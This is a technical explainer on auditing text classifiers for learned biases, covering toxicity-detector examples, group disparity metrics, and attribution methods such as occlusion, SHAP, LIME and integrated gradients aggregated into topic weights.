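# Detecting learned associations in text classifiers through explanation-based bias audits

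## What an explanation-based bias audit measures

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, usually with a score for how strongly the label applies. Developers generally train it on texts that people have already labelled, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions match those labels as often as possible. Anything in the texts that helps predict the label can influence those numbers, even if the developers didn't intend it. For example, if an unusually large share of the training comments that mention Muslims are abusive, a classifier trained to detect abuse may raise the score of every comment that contains the word "Muslim". Such a statistical link between a kind of word and a label is called a learned association.

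An explanation-based bias audit searches for learned associations by explaining individual predictions. For each word, the auditor computes an attribution, a number for how much that word raised or lowered the score in one prediction. The auditor then adds up the attributions by topic (family, violence, sex) over many texts and uses the totals as evidence of what the model has learned.

### How identity words came to signal abuse

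*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard example, a neural network that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or non-toxic, where "toxic" meant rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Early versions of the model gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Slides hosted by Data Council list other early scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. A notice that a gay and lesbian film festival starts today scored 0.82, and a plain definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46.

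The cause lay in the word counts. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. A common way to express such a skew is pointwise mutual information, which Wich, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets*, use to rank the words most typical of a class. For a word *w* and a class *c*,

$$\text{pmi}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}=\log\frac{p(w\mid c)}{p(w)}$$

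For "gay" and the toxic class, this gives log(3/0.5), or about 1.8 with natural logarithms. The score is about 0.7 for "Muslim" (0.2% against 0.1%) and slightly below zero for "atheist" (0.09% against 0.10%), so "atheist" was not a sign of toxicity in the data. If the training set had the same share of toxic comments as the test set, 9.6%, then somewhat over half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, but only about a fifth of those containing "Muslim" were. A word can evidently be associated with toxicity even when most comments containing it are not toxic.

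Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that an audit of the training set found that the toxic labels on comments with identity words were correct and that people used these words mostly in attacks. Dixon and colleagues tested whether this skew caused the classifier's bias. They added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to rebalance the overused identity words, and compared the result with a control model given 4,620 random comments. On 77,000 artificial sentences built around identity words, the probability that a toxic sentence outscored a harmless one rose from 0.952 to 0.960 with the balanced data and fell to 0.946 in the control. The gain is small, but the control shows that extra data alone did not produce it.

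Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, write that such skews can come from the make-up of the online population, the prejudices of the raters, and the way researchers choose which comments to label. They add that an unconstrained model will often learn the simplest associations that predict the labels. The problem can also occur with words unrelated to any social group. Wich and colleagues imagine a dataset whose abusive half is full of sports talk while the neutral half has little of it. A classifier trained on that set will learn to use sports vocabulary as a sign of abuse.

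A few years later, Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity-scoring service, still showed traces of the old pattern. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found "gay" in 4.1% of the machine-written texts that Perspective scored above 0.5, against 0.7% of all the texts. One of its authors read a random 50 and judged 32% to be false alarms and 34% toxic, with the rest unclear, so over-representation among flagged texts overstates the number of mistakes. Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its successors err in another direction. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current large language models as hate speech classifiers and found that most of the over-flagging gaps between groups disappeared once the wording was the same for every group. The remaining gap came from two models that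 failed to catch hatred of women.

### Two kinds of audit

Auditors use explanations for two different purposes, and the same number means something different in each.

In a task audit, the model does a job such as flagging abuse, and the auditor checks whether it relies on words that name a group or on topics associated with one. Such a topic is a proxy because it carries information about group membership without naming the group. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined harmless comments that GPT-4o had wrongly called toxic and found that roughly half contained no offensive term. To look for other possible causes, they took short comments that three other models had misjudged and had each model describe the most likely speaker and situation. They then measured which topics were stronger in the imagined scene than in the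 comment. Debate, conspiracy and politics stood out more in the false alarms than in comments the models had judged correctly. Putting a topic cue before a comment also changed the false alarm rate, which is better evidence than the imagined scenes that topics affect the decision.

In a group-prediction audit, the auditor trains a model to predict the group itself, such as a speaker's gender, in order to examine the weights it gives to features such as family or violence, not to use its predictions. Keith, Rojas Castro and Padó (2024), in *Computational Analysis of Gender Depiction in the Comedias of Calderón*, trained a classifier on the lines of 1,515 characters from 109 plays by the seventeenth-century Spanish dramatist Pedro Calderón de la Barca. Given a character's lines from a whole play, up to the model's limit of 512 word pieces, the classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure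 of precision and recall) of 0.83, against 0.38 for always guessing "male". They then identified the words with the strongest attributions. Words for friends, kissing, jealousy and despair moved predictions towards "female", while troops, infantry, tournaments and titles such as "Duke" and "Emperor" moved them towards "male". *How-to Guides for Specific Audiences* (2023) did something similar with instructional articles and found "cute" and "makeup" among the strongest signs of a guide for women.

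A heavy weight on "soldier" in the Calderón model reflects how Calderón wrote men, so it is not a defect. The same weight would be alarming in a model that screens job applications.

One weakness of group-prediction audits is that attributions can only reflect cues the model found, and sometimes it finds few. In *Utiliser l'explicabilité des modèles pour mettre en évidence les expressions genrées*, Buet, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024) predicted speakers' gender from French and Japanese broadcast transcripts, though they say prediction is not their aim, since sound would do it better. Their models scored between about 47 and 62 out of 100 on a measure that balances both genders. Buet and colleagues suspect that many of the segments, which were only about 20 to 40 words long, held no clue to the speaker's gender. Another weakness is that labelling errors can look like findings. The most "masculine"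 word in the Calderón study was *nosotras*, the feminine form of "we". No man in the corpus says it, but a female character mislabelled as male had said it in the training data. Most of the forty top-ranked word pieces occur only once or twice in the evaluation texts, which is a good reason to combine the results for individual words by topic before drawing conclusions.

### When an association is a bias

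Not every learned association is a bias. Dixon and colleagues point out that every classifier is meant to favour some texts over others, as when a toxicity model gives toxic comments higher scores. They reserve the term "unintended bias" for differences the designers did not intend, such as scores that depend on which group a comment mentions.

Whether a word is legitimate evidence for a label depends on what the label means. A threat announces violence, so "kill" and "shoot" bear directly on whether a text is a threat. If an audit finds that a threat detector gives violent words a large weight, the detector is probably working as intended. "Woman" only indicates what a comment is about. It predicted abuse in the misogyny datasets of the last decade because researchers had collected more hateful than friendly comments containing it. The association was accurate for the training set, but it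 is illegitimate as a rule because it came from how the comments were collected and would not hold in an ordinary day's posts.

Slurs fall between fair and unfair evidence of toxicity. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, left comments with slurs out of their fairness tests because a slur can reasonably count as direct evidence of toxicity. Yet members of a group also use slurs for themselves in a friendly way, and Wang and Song traced most of the apparent over-flagging gaps in their test suite to these reclaimed slurs. A classifier can also give fair evidence too much weight. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), an average of 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores were profane or aggressive but attacked no protected group. It is sensible for a hate detector to consider profanity, but these detectors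 seem to weigh it too heavily, and an audit that only checks for a list of forbidden words would not reveal this error of degree.

Dixon and colleagues also distinguish bias in a model from unfairness in its use. Suppose a model overestimates the toxicity of comments containing the word "gay". If a site deletes high-scoring comments, the bias makes it harder to discuss gay life there. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, they publish those comments earlier. If they publish everything in one batch, the bias may harm nobody. An audit of weights can detect the model's bias but not the resulting harm, which depends on how people use the scores.

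In a group-prediction audit, the auditor wants to find differences between groups, and so tests whether an association is informative. For example, only one character in one Calderón tragedy, a man, addresses the character Becoquín, so the name perfectly predicts a male speaker but is uninformative about gender. Keith and colleagues therefore masked 751 character names, along with every word that occurs in only one play.

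### Measuring outcomes for groups

Before looking inside a model, an auditor can check how its errors fall. Three rates matter for an abuse detector. Accuracy is the share of all comments it labels correctly. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless comments it flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of abusive comments it misses. A group disparity is a difference between groups in one of these rates. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues compute it as

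$$\text{Disp}_{\text{metric}}=\sum_{g\in G}\left|\,\text{metric}_g-\overline{\text{metric}}_G\,\right|$$

where *G* is the set of groups, metric₍g₎ is the rate for comments about group *g*, and the barred term is the average over the groups. Dixon and colleagues had used nearly the same sum, with the rate on the whole test set in place of the average.

Take an invented detector and 100 comments about each of two religious groups, 80 harmless and 20 abusive.

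| | About Muslims | About Christians | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments flagged (FPR) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 5 points |
| Abusive comments missed (FNR) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 20 points |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

For the false negative rate, the average is 20%, each group lies 10 points away from it, and the disparity is 20. Accuracy shows no disparity because the detector makes ten mistakes for each group, even though it wrongly flags comments defending Muslims a little more often and misses more abuse of Christians. Real models can behave this way. In tests by Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, one version of BERT, a widely used language model, had disparities between comments about Black and white people of 0.00 points for accuracy, 3.90 for false positives and 7.98 for false negatives. Since the formula is a sum, values for three religions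 tend to be larger than values for two genders, and the two should not be compared directly.

All three rates depend on the score threshold for flagging a comment, so moving the threshold can change the results. Borkan and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by comparing how comments rank. One of their measures is the probability that a harmless comment about the group gets a lower score than a toxic comment from the rest of the data. A low value suggests false positives at many thresholds.

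Group disparities compare different comments, and people write about different groups in different ways. Individual unfairness removes that difference by changing only the sensitive tokens, the words that name or mark a social group, and measuring how far the prediction moves:

$$\text{IU}(x)=\left|\,f_{\hat y}(x)-\frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g'\neq g} f_{\hat y}\big(x^{(g')}\big)\right|$$

Here *f* is the probability the model gives to the label it originally predicted, *x* is a text about group *g*, and *x*⁽ᵍ′⁾ is the same text rewritten for group *g*′. If a comment about Muslims gets a toxicity probability of 0.70, and the versions about Christians and Jews get 0.40 and 0.50, the swapped average is 0.45 and the individual unfairness is 0.25. Differences in opposite directions can cancel in the average. If the two swapped versions had gotten 0.90 and 0.50, the individual unfairness would have been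 zero.

The two families of measures can give very different results. For ordinary BERT and religion, the false negative disparity was 30.9 points, while the average individual unfairness was only 1.27 points. Much of such a gap may come from what people say about each religion and how they say it, with the religion's name playing a minor part.

Wang and Song ran a controlled comparison using 421 sentence frames from HateCheck, a published test suite. They filled in each frame for the same seven groups and compared a model's errors on one group with its average error on the other six in the same frame. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 0.95, but Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points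 more often. The sentences in each frame differed only in the group named, so other differences in wording cannot explain these gaps.

### What explanations add

An outcome measure gives the size of a gap but not its cause. A swap test comes closer to finding the cause, but it covers only the words the auditor thought to swap, and words like "childcare" and "football" have no counterpart in the way that "women" has "men". Attributions cover every word in the text. Wich and colleagues describe a harmless comment that a classifier calls abusive, where the explanation marks "Islam" as highly relevant. This gives the auditor a possible reason for the error and a place to look in the training data.

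An association flagged by an audit is still only a candidate for bias. *GECOBench* (2024), a benchmark for explanations on gendered text, warns that developers cannot tell from attributions alone whether a suspicious weight on a gender word comes from real bias in the model or from some other artefact of the data. There is still a case for using explanations, because outcome measures have problems too. Jourdan (2024), in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, turned to explanations after finding that standard fairness measures were inconsistent on small datasets of professional biographies.

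Counting words in the training data takes less work than either method, but it shows what the corpus contains, while attributions are meant to show what the model uses. *Is My Model Biased?* (Godoy and Tommasel, 2021) compared the two on three misogyny datasets. It ranked words by how disproportionately they occurred in misogynous texts, by the score a trained model gave to a text consisting of that word alone, and by SHAP, an attribution method. On tweets from an Italian-organised shared task, the three top-five lists had only one word in common, a slur. "Women" was among the most influential words by attribution but missing from the top five by counts. Longer lists would surely overlap more, but a word that occurs disproportionately in misogynous texts does not necessarily have a large influence on the model.

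An auditor who is mainly interested in the corpus can leave out the classifier and count topics directly. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Topic Modeling for Gender Bias Discovery in English and Swedish*, used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words which tend to occur together, on 100,000 news articles in each language. They seeded three topics with a few gendered words and examined which other words were grouped with them. In both languages, the feminine words were grouped with words about family, relationships and communication. The masculine topic was about crime and punishment in Swedish but had no clear theme in English, where men appeared as the default person. To avoid building in the link between women and family, the researchers left "mother", "wife" and similar words out of one seed list, and the link still appeared. *Automatic Classification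 of News Subjects in Broadcast News* (2024) used a language model to label the topics in 11,700 hours of French television and radio, in order to measure how men's and women's presence varies by subject.

Developers can use such counts to spot a possible problem before training begins, but the counts cannot establish that a model trained on the corpus relies on the pattern. Outsiders also often have no access to a commercial model's training data. An audit examines the model itself, so it can test for this reliance without the training data.

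The auditor picks a model and a set of texts, and collects the model's predictions. An attribution method then gives each word in each text a weight, measured against a baseline input, an "empty" version of the text. The auditor uses a topic lexicon, a list of words sorted under topics such as family, violence and sex, to combine the word weights into one weight per topic. The auditor then compares these topic weights across groups, models or explanation methods, and checks them against the disparities and swap tests. If a topic weight looks both real and illegitimate, developers can retrain the model with a penalty for relying on that topic's words.

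## How a word gets its weight in one prediction

Most attribution methods compare the model's score for the original text with its scores for altered versions. These methods alter the text in different ways, so they can give the same word different weights.

In a hypothetical example, an auditor tests an abuse detector on a short text that contains the words "woman" and "attacked". The auditor masks one or both words by replacing them with a neutral placeholder, then runs the model on each version.

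| Words present | Probability of abuse |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| "Woman" only | 0.30 |
| "Attacked" only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Together the two words raise the score by 0.70. The methods below disagree about how much of that rise belongs to "woman".

### Occlusion

Occlusion is the simplest method. The auditor removes or masks one word, runs the model again and records the change:

$$a_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

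Here *f*(*x*) is the score of the full text and *f*(*x*∖*i*) is the score without word *i*. Without "woman" the score falls from 0.80 to 0.40, so "woman" gets a weight of 0.40. Without "attacked" it falls to 0.30, so "attacked" gets 0.50. These weights sum to 0.90, which is more than the 0.70 that the words contribute together.

The gap comes from an interaction between the words. On its own, "woman" adds 0.20 to the score of the empty text, and "attacked" adds 0.30. The full text scores 0.80, which is 0.20 more than the 0.60 it would score if the two effects only added up. Removing either word loses this extra 0.20, so occlusion counts it twice, once for each word.

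Occlusion can also give a word too little weight. Suppose a text contains two insults, and the model scores it 0.80 if at least one is present and 0.10 otherwise. Removing either one leaves the score at 0.80, so both get a weight of zero. A repeated word causes the same problem. For this reason, when Buet and colleagues applied occlusion to their gender classifiers, they masked every occurrence of a word at once.

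Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used occlusion to study a model's mistakes. They erased words from film reviews and measured how the probability of the correct label changed. Some words had negative weights, meaning that erasing them raised this probability. One was "skip" in the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". The model had evidently learned to associate "skip" with bad films, which made the correct label less probable here.

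The method runs the model once for the full text and once for each distinct word. This took Buet and colleagues about a minute on 525 segments of French reality television.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. For a text, the words are the players and the classifier's score is the payoff. The auditor starts from the empty text, adds the words one at a time and notes how much each one changes the score. A word's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the score over all possible orders.

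The two words in the example can be added in only two orders. "Woman" adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, which averages to 0.30. "Attacked" adds 0.30 or 0.50, which averages to 0.40. The values sum to 0.70, the full change, because each word gets its own effect plus half of the interaction. In the text with two insults, each insult would get 0.35 instead of zero.

For a text with a set *N* of *n* words, the formula is

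$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change that word *i* makes when it is added to the words in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before *i*.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) builds the SHAP method on Shapley values. It considers all explanations that give each word one weight and add the weights up, and requires three properties. The weights plus the score of the empty text must equal the model's score (local accuracy). An absent word must get a weight of zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, its weight must not fall (consistency). Of these explanations, only Shapley values have all three properties. Occlusion lacks local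 accuracy, as the sum of 0.90 shows.

The proof settles how to divide the score among the words once the auditor has a score for every subset of them, but those scores are hard to get. A text of 20 words has about a million subsets, and one of 30 words has about a billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing the shares exactly is NP-hard. In practice, auditors therefore estimate them from a sample of subsets.

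Most models also cannot process a text with gaps. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, the score of a subset of words is the model's average score over the ways of filling the gaps, given the words that remain. To make this computable, they suggest assuming that the missing words are independent of the remaining ones. This is a poor assumption for language, where "New" makes "York" much more likely. Some of the combinations may also be unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suspect that the model's reactions to such inputs could distort the weights.

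### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, replaces the complicated model with a simple one that behaves similarly for texts close to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. The software deletes random sets of words from the text, runs the model on each altered version, and gives more importance to versions that resemble the original. It then fits a linear model that predicts the scores from which words are present:

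$$\min_{\beta}\sum_{z}\pi(z)\Big(f(z)-\beta_0-\sum_i\beta_i z_i\Big)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

In each version *z*, the number *z*ᵢ is 1 if word *i* is present and 0 if not. *D* is the version's distance from the original text, and the width σ sets how quickly a version's importance falls as *D* grows. The coefficient βᵢ is the attribution of word *i*.

If all four versions in the two-word example count equally, the fit gives 0.30 for "woman" and 0.40 for "attacked", the same as the Shapley values. But the fitted line gives 0.75 for the full text instead of 0.80, because a straight line cannot reproduce the interaction between the words. If the empty text counts for almost nothing, the coefficients move towards the occlusion weights of 0.40 and 0.50. The choice of width can therefore change the result even when the model and text stay the same.

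Lundberg and Lee proved that one choice of importance makes this regression return the Shapley values exactly. A version that keeps *k* of *n* words must count

$$\pi(z)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

Kernel SHAP is a variant of LIME that uses the Shapley formula to weight versions of a text with words removed. In a ten-word text, a version that keeps one word or nine words counts 70 times as much as a version that keeps five. LIME's usual formula favours only the nearly complete versions. Kernel SHAP needs fewer runs of the model than direct sampling to reach similar accuracy.

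LIME can expose learned associations that accuracy figures don't show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of new messages from the same collection. LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

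Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a large random forest's prediction using 5,000 altered texts. Neural networks take longer. Buet and colleagues needed about an hour to explain 525 segments, even with only 200 altered versions of each, while occlusion took a minute for the same segments. Ribeiro and colleagues limited the number of words that can get a weight to keep explanations readable. An audit that adds up weights by topic should probably drop this limit, since it sets many small contributions to zero.

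The weights can differ between runs because LIME deletes words at random. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists this instability among five recurring problems, along with heavy computation and the possibility that the simple model fits the original badly. More samples help with some texts. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial words that determined the label in part of the training data and confirmed that the models had learned to rely on them. They then measured what share of the top-ranked words were planted. For BERT on toxic comments, LIME's share rose from 67% with 100 samples to 98% with 1,000. When a planted word determined the label only if a second word was also present, the share was just 59% with 3,000 samples.

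### What theory proves about LIME on text

In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) proved that the weights from the default text version of LIME settle around fixed values as the number of altered texts grows. These values depend only on the model, the text and the settings, so differences between runs are sampling noise, which more samples can reduce.

The number of samples that guarantees this is too large to use in practice. It grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, and at the default width it includes a factor of *e*¹⁶⁰. But in 100 runs with only the default 5,000 samples, on texts with 29 and 35 distinct words, the weights were close to the theoretical values.

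The fixed values are also linear in the model. If a model's score is the sum of two smaller models' scores, its LIME weights are the sums of theirs. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its weights are the averages of its trees' weights. This allowed Mardaoui and Garreau to work out what LIME does for simple models and use those results to analyze more complex ones.

For a model that only checks whether one particular word is present, LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and every other word a weight of 0. For a rule that requires *p* words at once, their formulas imply that each required word gets about

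$$\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

if the text is long and the width is large, while the other words get almost nothing. Each word in a two-word rule gets 0.5, and each word in a three-word rule gets 0.3. The Shapley values would be 1/2 and 1/3. LIME therefore identifies the right words, but its weights for a three-word rule add up to 0.9, not 1. The same reasoning covers decision trees built from such rules, such as one that responds to "food", or to "about" and "everything" together.

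Even correct weights can mislead an auditor who reads them one word at a time. If a model raises the score only when "woman" and "attacked" occur together, "woman" gets a weight of 0.5 although it has no effect alone. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives a real example in which a neural network correctly judged "This is not bad" to be positive. LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", so someone who saw only the weight for "bad" could conclude that the network treats "bad" as praise.

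Mardaoui and Garreau also found that the weights are meaningful for linear models. These models represent a text by the TF-IDF value of each word, which is high if the word is frequent in the text but rare in the whole collection. If λⱼ is the model's coefficient for word *j* and φⱼ is the word's TF-IDF value in the text, the LIME weight is approximately

$$\beta_j\approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\varphi_j$$

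The weight has the right sign and grows with the coefficient. It also depends on the text, so the same word can get a larger weight where it occurs more often.

The formula for linear models assumes an infinitely large width, though it matched experiments at the default width well. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and the choice can change the sign of a word's weight. In one example, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Their proofs that the weights are meaningful cover only simple trees and linear models, and may not carry over to a network like BERT.

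### Integrated gradients

The integrated gradients method uses a neural network's internal values. The network first turns each word into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. A gradient is the rate at which the score would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. Software can compute the gradients for all the words at once, so they take little computation.

A gradient at the actual text can miss an important input, however. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. Their solution is to start at a baseline input *x*′, move in a straight line to the real input *x*, and sum the gradients along the way:

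$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in their example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in score. In general, the attributions sum to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness.

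To apply the method to "woman" and "attacked", the auditor needs the scores between the four versions. Suppose the score is 0.10 + 0.20*u* + 0.30*v* + 0.20*uv*, where *u* and *v* go from 0 (masked) to 1 (present) for "woman" and "attacked". Along the path, the gradient for "woman" rises from 0.20 to 0.40 and averages 0.30. The gradient for "attacked" rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and averages 0.40. The two averages are again the Shapley values, and the gradients at the end of the path are the occlusion weights.

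Integrated gradients match Shapley values for some functions but not others. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

Software approximates the integral with a sum over many steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise checking the total and adding steps if it is off. A translation model needed up to 1,000 steps. The method took Buet and colleagues about 30 minutes on the same 525 segments.

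Its main weakness for text is that the path includes inputs no writer could produce. A point halfway between a placeholder and "woman" is not the embedding of any word, but the model's behaviour there still counts towards the sum. Even so, the method usefully revealed that the name "charles" pushed predictions towards "yes or no" in a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need.

### Attention

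Many language models contain attention weights, which determine how much each word's representation draws on the other words. They are convenient as explanations because the model already computes them, and Li and colleagues considered them an important way to explain tasks such as translation, where words in the output correspond to words in the input. Their use as attributions is disputed because they don't capture all of a word's effect on the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that in a recurrent network with attention, a word also affects the prediction through the network's memory. Attention weights also have no sign, so an auditor cannot tell from them whether a word raised or lowered the score. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues cite research showing that developers can train a model to give little apparent importance to sensitive words while its predictions remain biased.

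### The baseline input

Each method needs a version of the text in which a word is absent, and there is no obvious way to represent that absence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no information. For text they use all-zero embeddings, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. Other common choices are the padding token, which extends short texts to a standard length, and the mask token, which marks hidden words during BERT's training.

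*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for using the mask token as the baseline. The padding embedding is untrained and might lie close to a real word, whereas the model has been trained to treat a mask as a stand-in for any word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) supports this with measurements. The model's output was 0.08 for a 50-token text made of masks and 0.69 for one made of padding. For one-token texts, both outputs were about 1.4, so even masks are not neutral in very short texts.

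The evidence for mask baselines is mixed. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared four baselines and rated zeros best, with masks close behind. For BERT on toxic comments, Bastings and colleagues found that integrated gradients ranked a single planted word first in 69% of texts with a mask baseline, 41% with zeros and 36% with padding. With LIME, however, the token for unknown words often worked better than the mask. They suspect this is because the texts used to train BERT for a specific task contain unknown words but no masks.

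Models that generate text one word at a time usually have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that such models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. One alternative is to substitute a real word. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), a guide to a widely used explanation library, recommends a baseline that fits the context, such as "Sarah" in place of "Dave".

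In a bias audit, replacing a word with another real word instead of a mask can change what its occlusion weight measures. Suppose the invented detector scores the text 0.60 when "man" replaces "woman". The occlusion weight of "woman" is then 0.20, half of the 0.40 measured against a mask. The 0.20 isolates the effect of gender, while the 0.40 also includes the effect of mentioning a person at all.

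### From raw scores to one weight per word

The auditor must also decide whether to explain the classifier's probability or its log-odds. A probability *p* can never exceed 1, so a word has little room to raise it when the model is already confident. Log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), have no upper limit. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 is only 0.01 in probability, but about 0.70 in log-odds, as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.67. Weights computed from probabilities therefore give confident predictions less influence when an auditor combines them over many texts.

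The scale also affects interactions. In log-odds, the Shapley values of "woman" and "attacked" are 1.57 and 2.01, and their interaction is 12% of the total change, compared with 29% in probabilities. Some of the apparent interaction between the two words therefore came from the scale.

*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes an explanation library that uses the model's raw scores by default, because raising one class's probability lowers the others. In the tests by Bastings and colleagues, this choice mattered only for integrated gradients. With a mask baseline and 100 steps, the method's success rate on toxic comments fell from 69% to 27% when they explained probabilities instead of raw scores. Buet and colleagues also tried a coarser measure for occlusion, which records only whether the predicted label changes. Occluding a single word usually does not change the label,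 so this measure discards a lot of information.

Models such as BERT often split uncommon words into pieces. If "childcare" becomes "child" and "care" with weights of 0.20 and −0.05, the whole word could get 0.15 (the sum), 0.075 (the average) or 0.20 (the largest). Only the sum preserves completeness. If the auditor leaves the pieces separate, "care" may be counted with a different word. Poché and colleagues' library reports whole words by default because pieces are hard to interpret. With occlusion, LIME or SHAP, the auditor can avoid the problem by masking all the pieces of a word together.

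Gradient methods add one more step, because they produce a number for every dimension of a word's embedding. Two common ways to reduce this list *a*₁, …, *a*_d to a single number are the mean and the L2 norm:

$$\text{mean}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}a_k,\qquad \text{L2}=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d}a_k^2}$$

For the list (0.3, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2), the mean is 0.05 and the L2 norm is about 0.42. Reversing every sign changes the mean to −0.05 but leaves the L2 norm the same. The mean keeps the direction of the push but lets positive and negative parts cancel, while the L2 norm keeps only the size. *HCDIR* (2023), a system for detecting and softening hateful comments, takes the mean of the integrated gradients and treats a positive result as support for the predicted class and a negative one as evidence against it.

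This reading makes sense for integrated gradients, where each number is already a contribution to the score and the mean is their sum divided by a constant. It does not work for plain gradients, because their mean gives the effect of increasing every dimension by the same small amount, which does not correspond to adding or removing a word. This may help explain a result by Bastings and colleagues. With BERT, the L2 norm of plain gradients found at least 99% of the planted words in seven of nine tests, while the mean found between 34% and 46%. With an older type of recurrent network, the L2 norm found only about half of the planted words in most tests.

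Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues also found that L2 versions flag biased predictions better than mean versions, and they attribute this to the difficulty of getting the direction right. An L2 norm can show that "football" mattered to a gender classifier, but the auditor needs a signed weight to know whether the word pushed the prediction towards "male" or "female".

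## How word weights are added up into topic weights

A classifier's vocabulary can contain tens of thousands of words, and even the most influential ones occur in only a small share of the texts. In *Multi-resolution Interpretation and Diagnostics Tool for Natural Language Classifiers*, Jalali, Zhou and Yu (2023) estimate that an auditor might have to review at least the top 100 words to cover a good part of a dataset. Topic weights reduce such a list to a handful of numbers. However, how the auditor assigns words to topics and combines their attributions can change the ranking of the topics, even if every word weight is correct.

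### Assigning words to topics

The simplest option is a fixed topic lexicon such as LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which experts compiled by hand for research on psychology and social life. Its 2015 version sorts 6,548 words into 85 categories, 52 about topics and 33 about grammar (Lin and Morency, 2023, *SENTECON*). LIWC has categories for family, sexual matters and death, but none for violence. An auditor who needs one must build it or use a related category such as anger, which contains the word "war".

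Empath, a lexicon with about 16,000 words in 194 categories, was a response to such gaps. Fast, Chen and Bernstein (2016), in *Empath*, describe how it grows a category from two to five seed words. They trained a small neural network on 1.8 billion words of amateur fiction, which gave each word an embedding that reflects the company it keeps. For a category named *c* with a set of seed words *S*, the software adds up the embeddings of the name and the seeds,

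$$\text{query}(c,S)=v(c)+\sum_{t\in S}v(t)$$

and collects the words whose embeddings point in the most similar direction. Three paid workers then rate each candidate, and the word stays if at least two of them consider it related to the topic. About 96% of the candidates passed. Checking all 200 categories of the original version cost $840.

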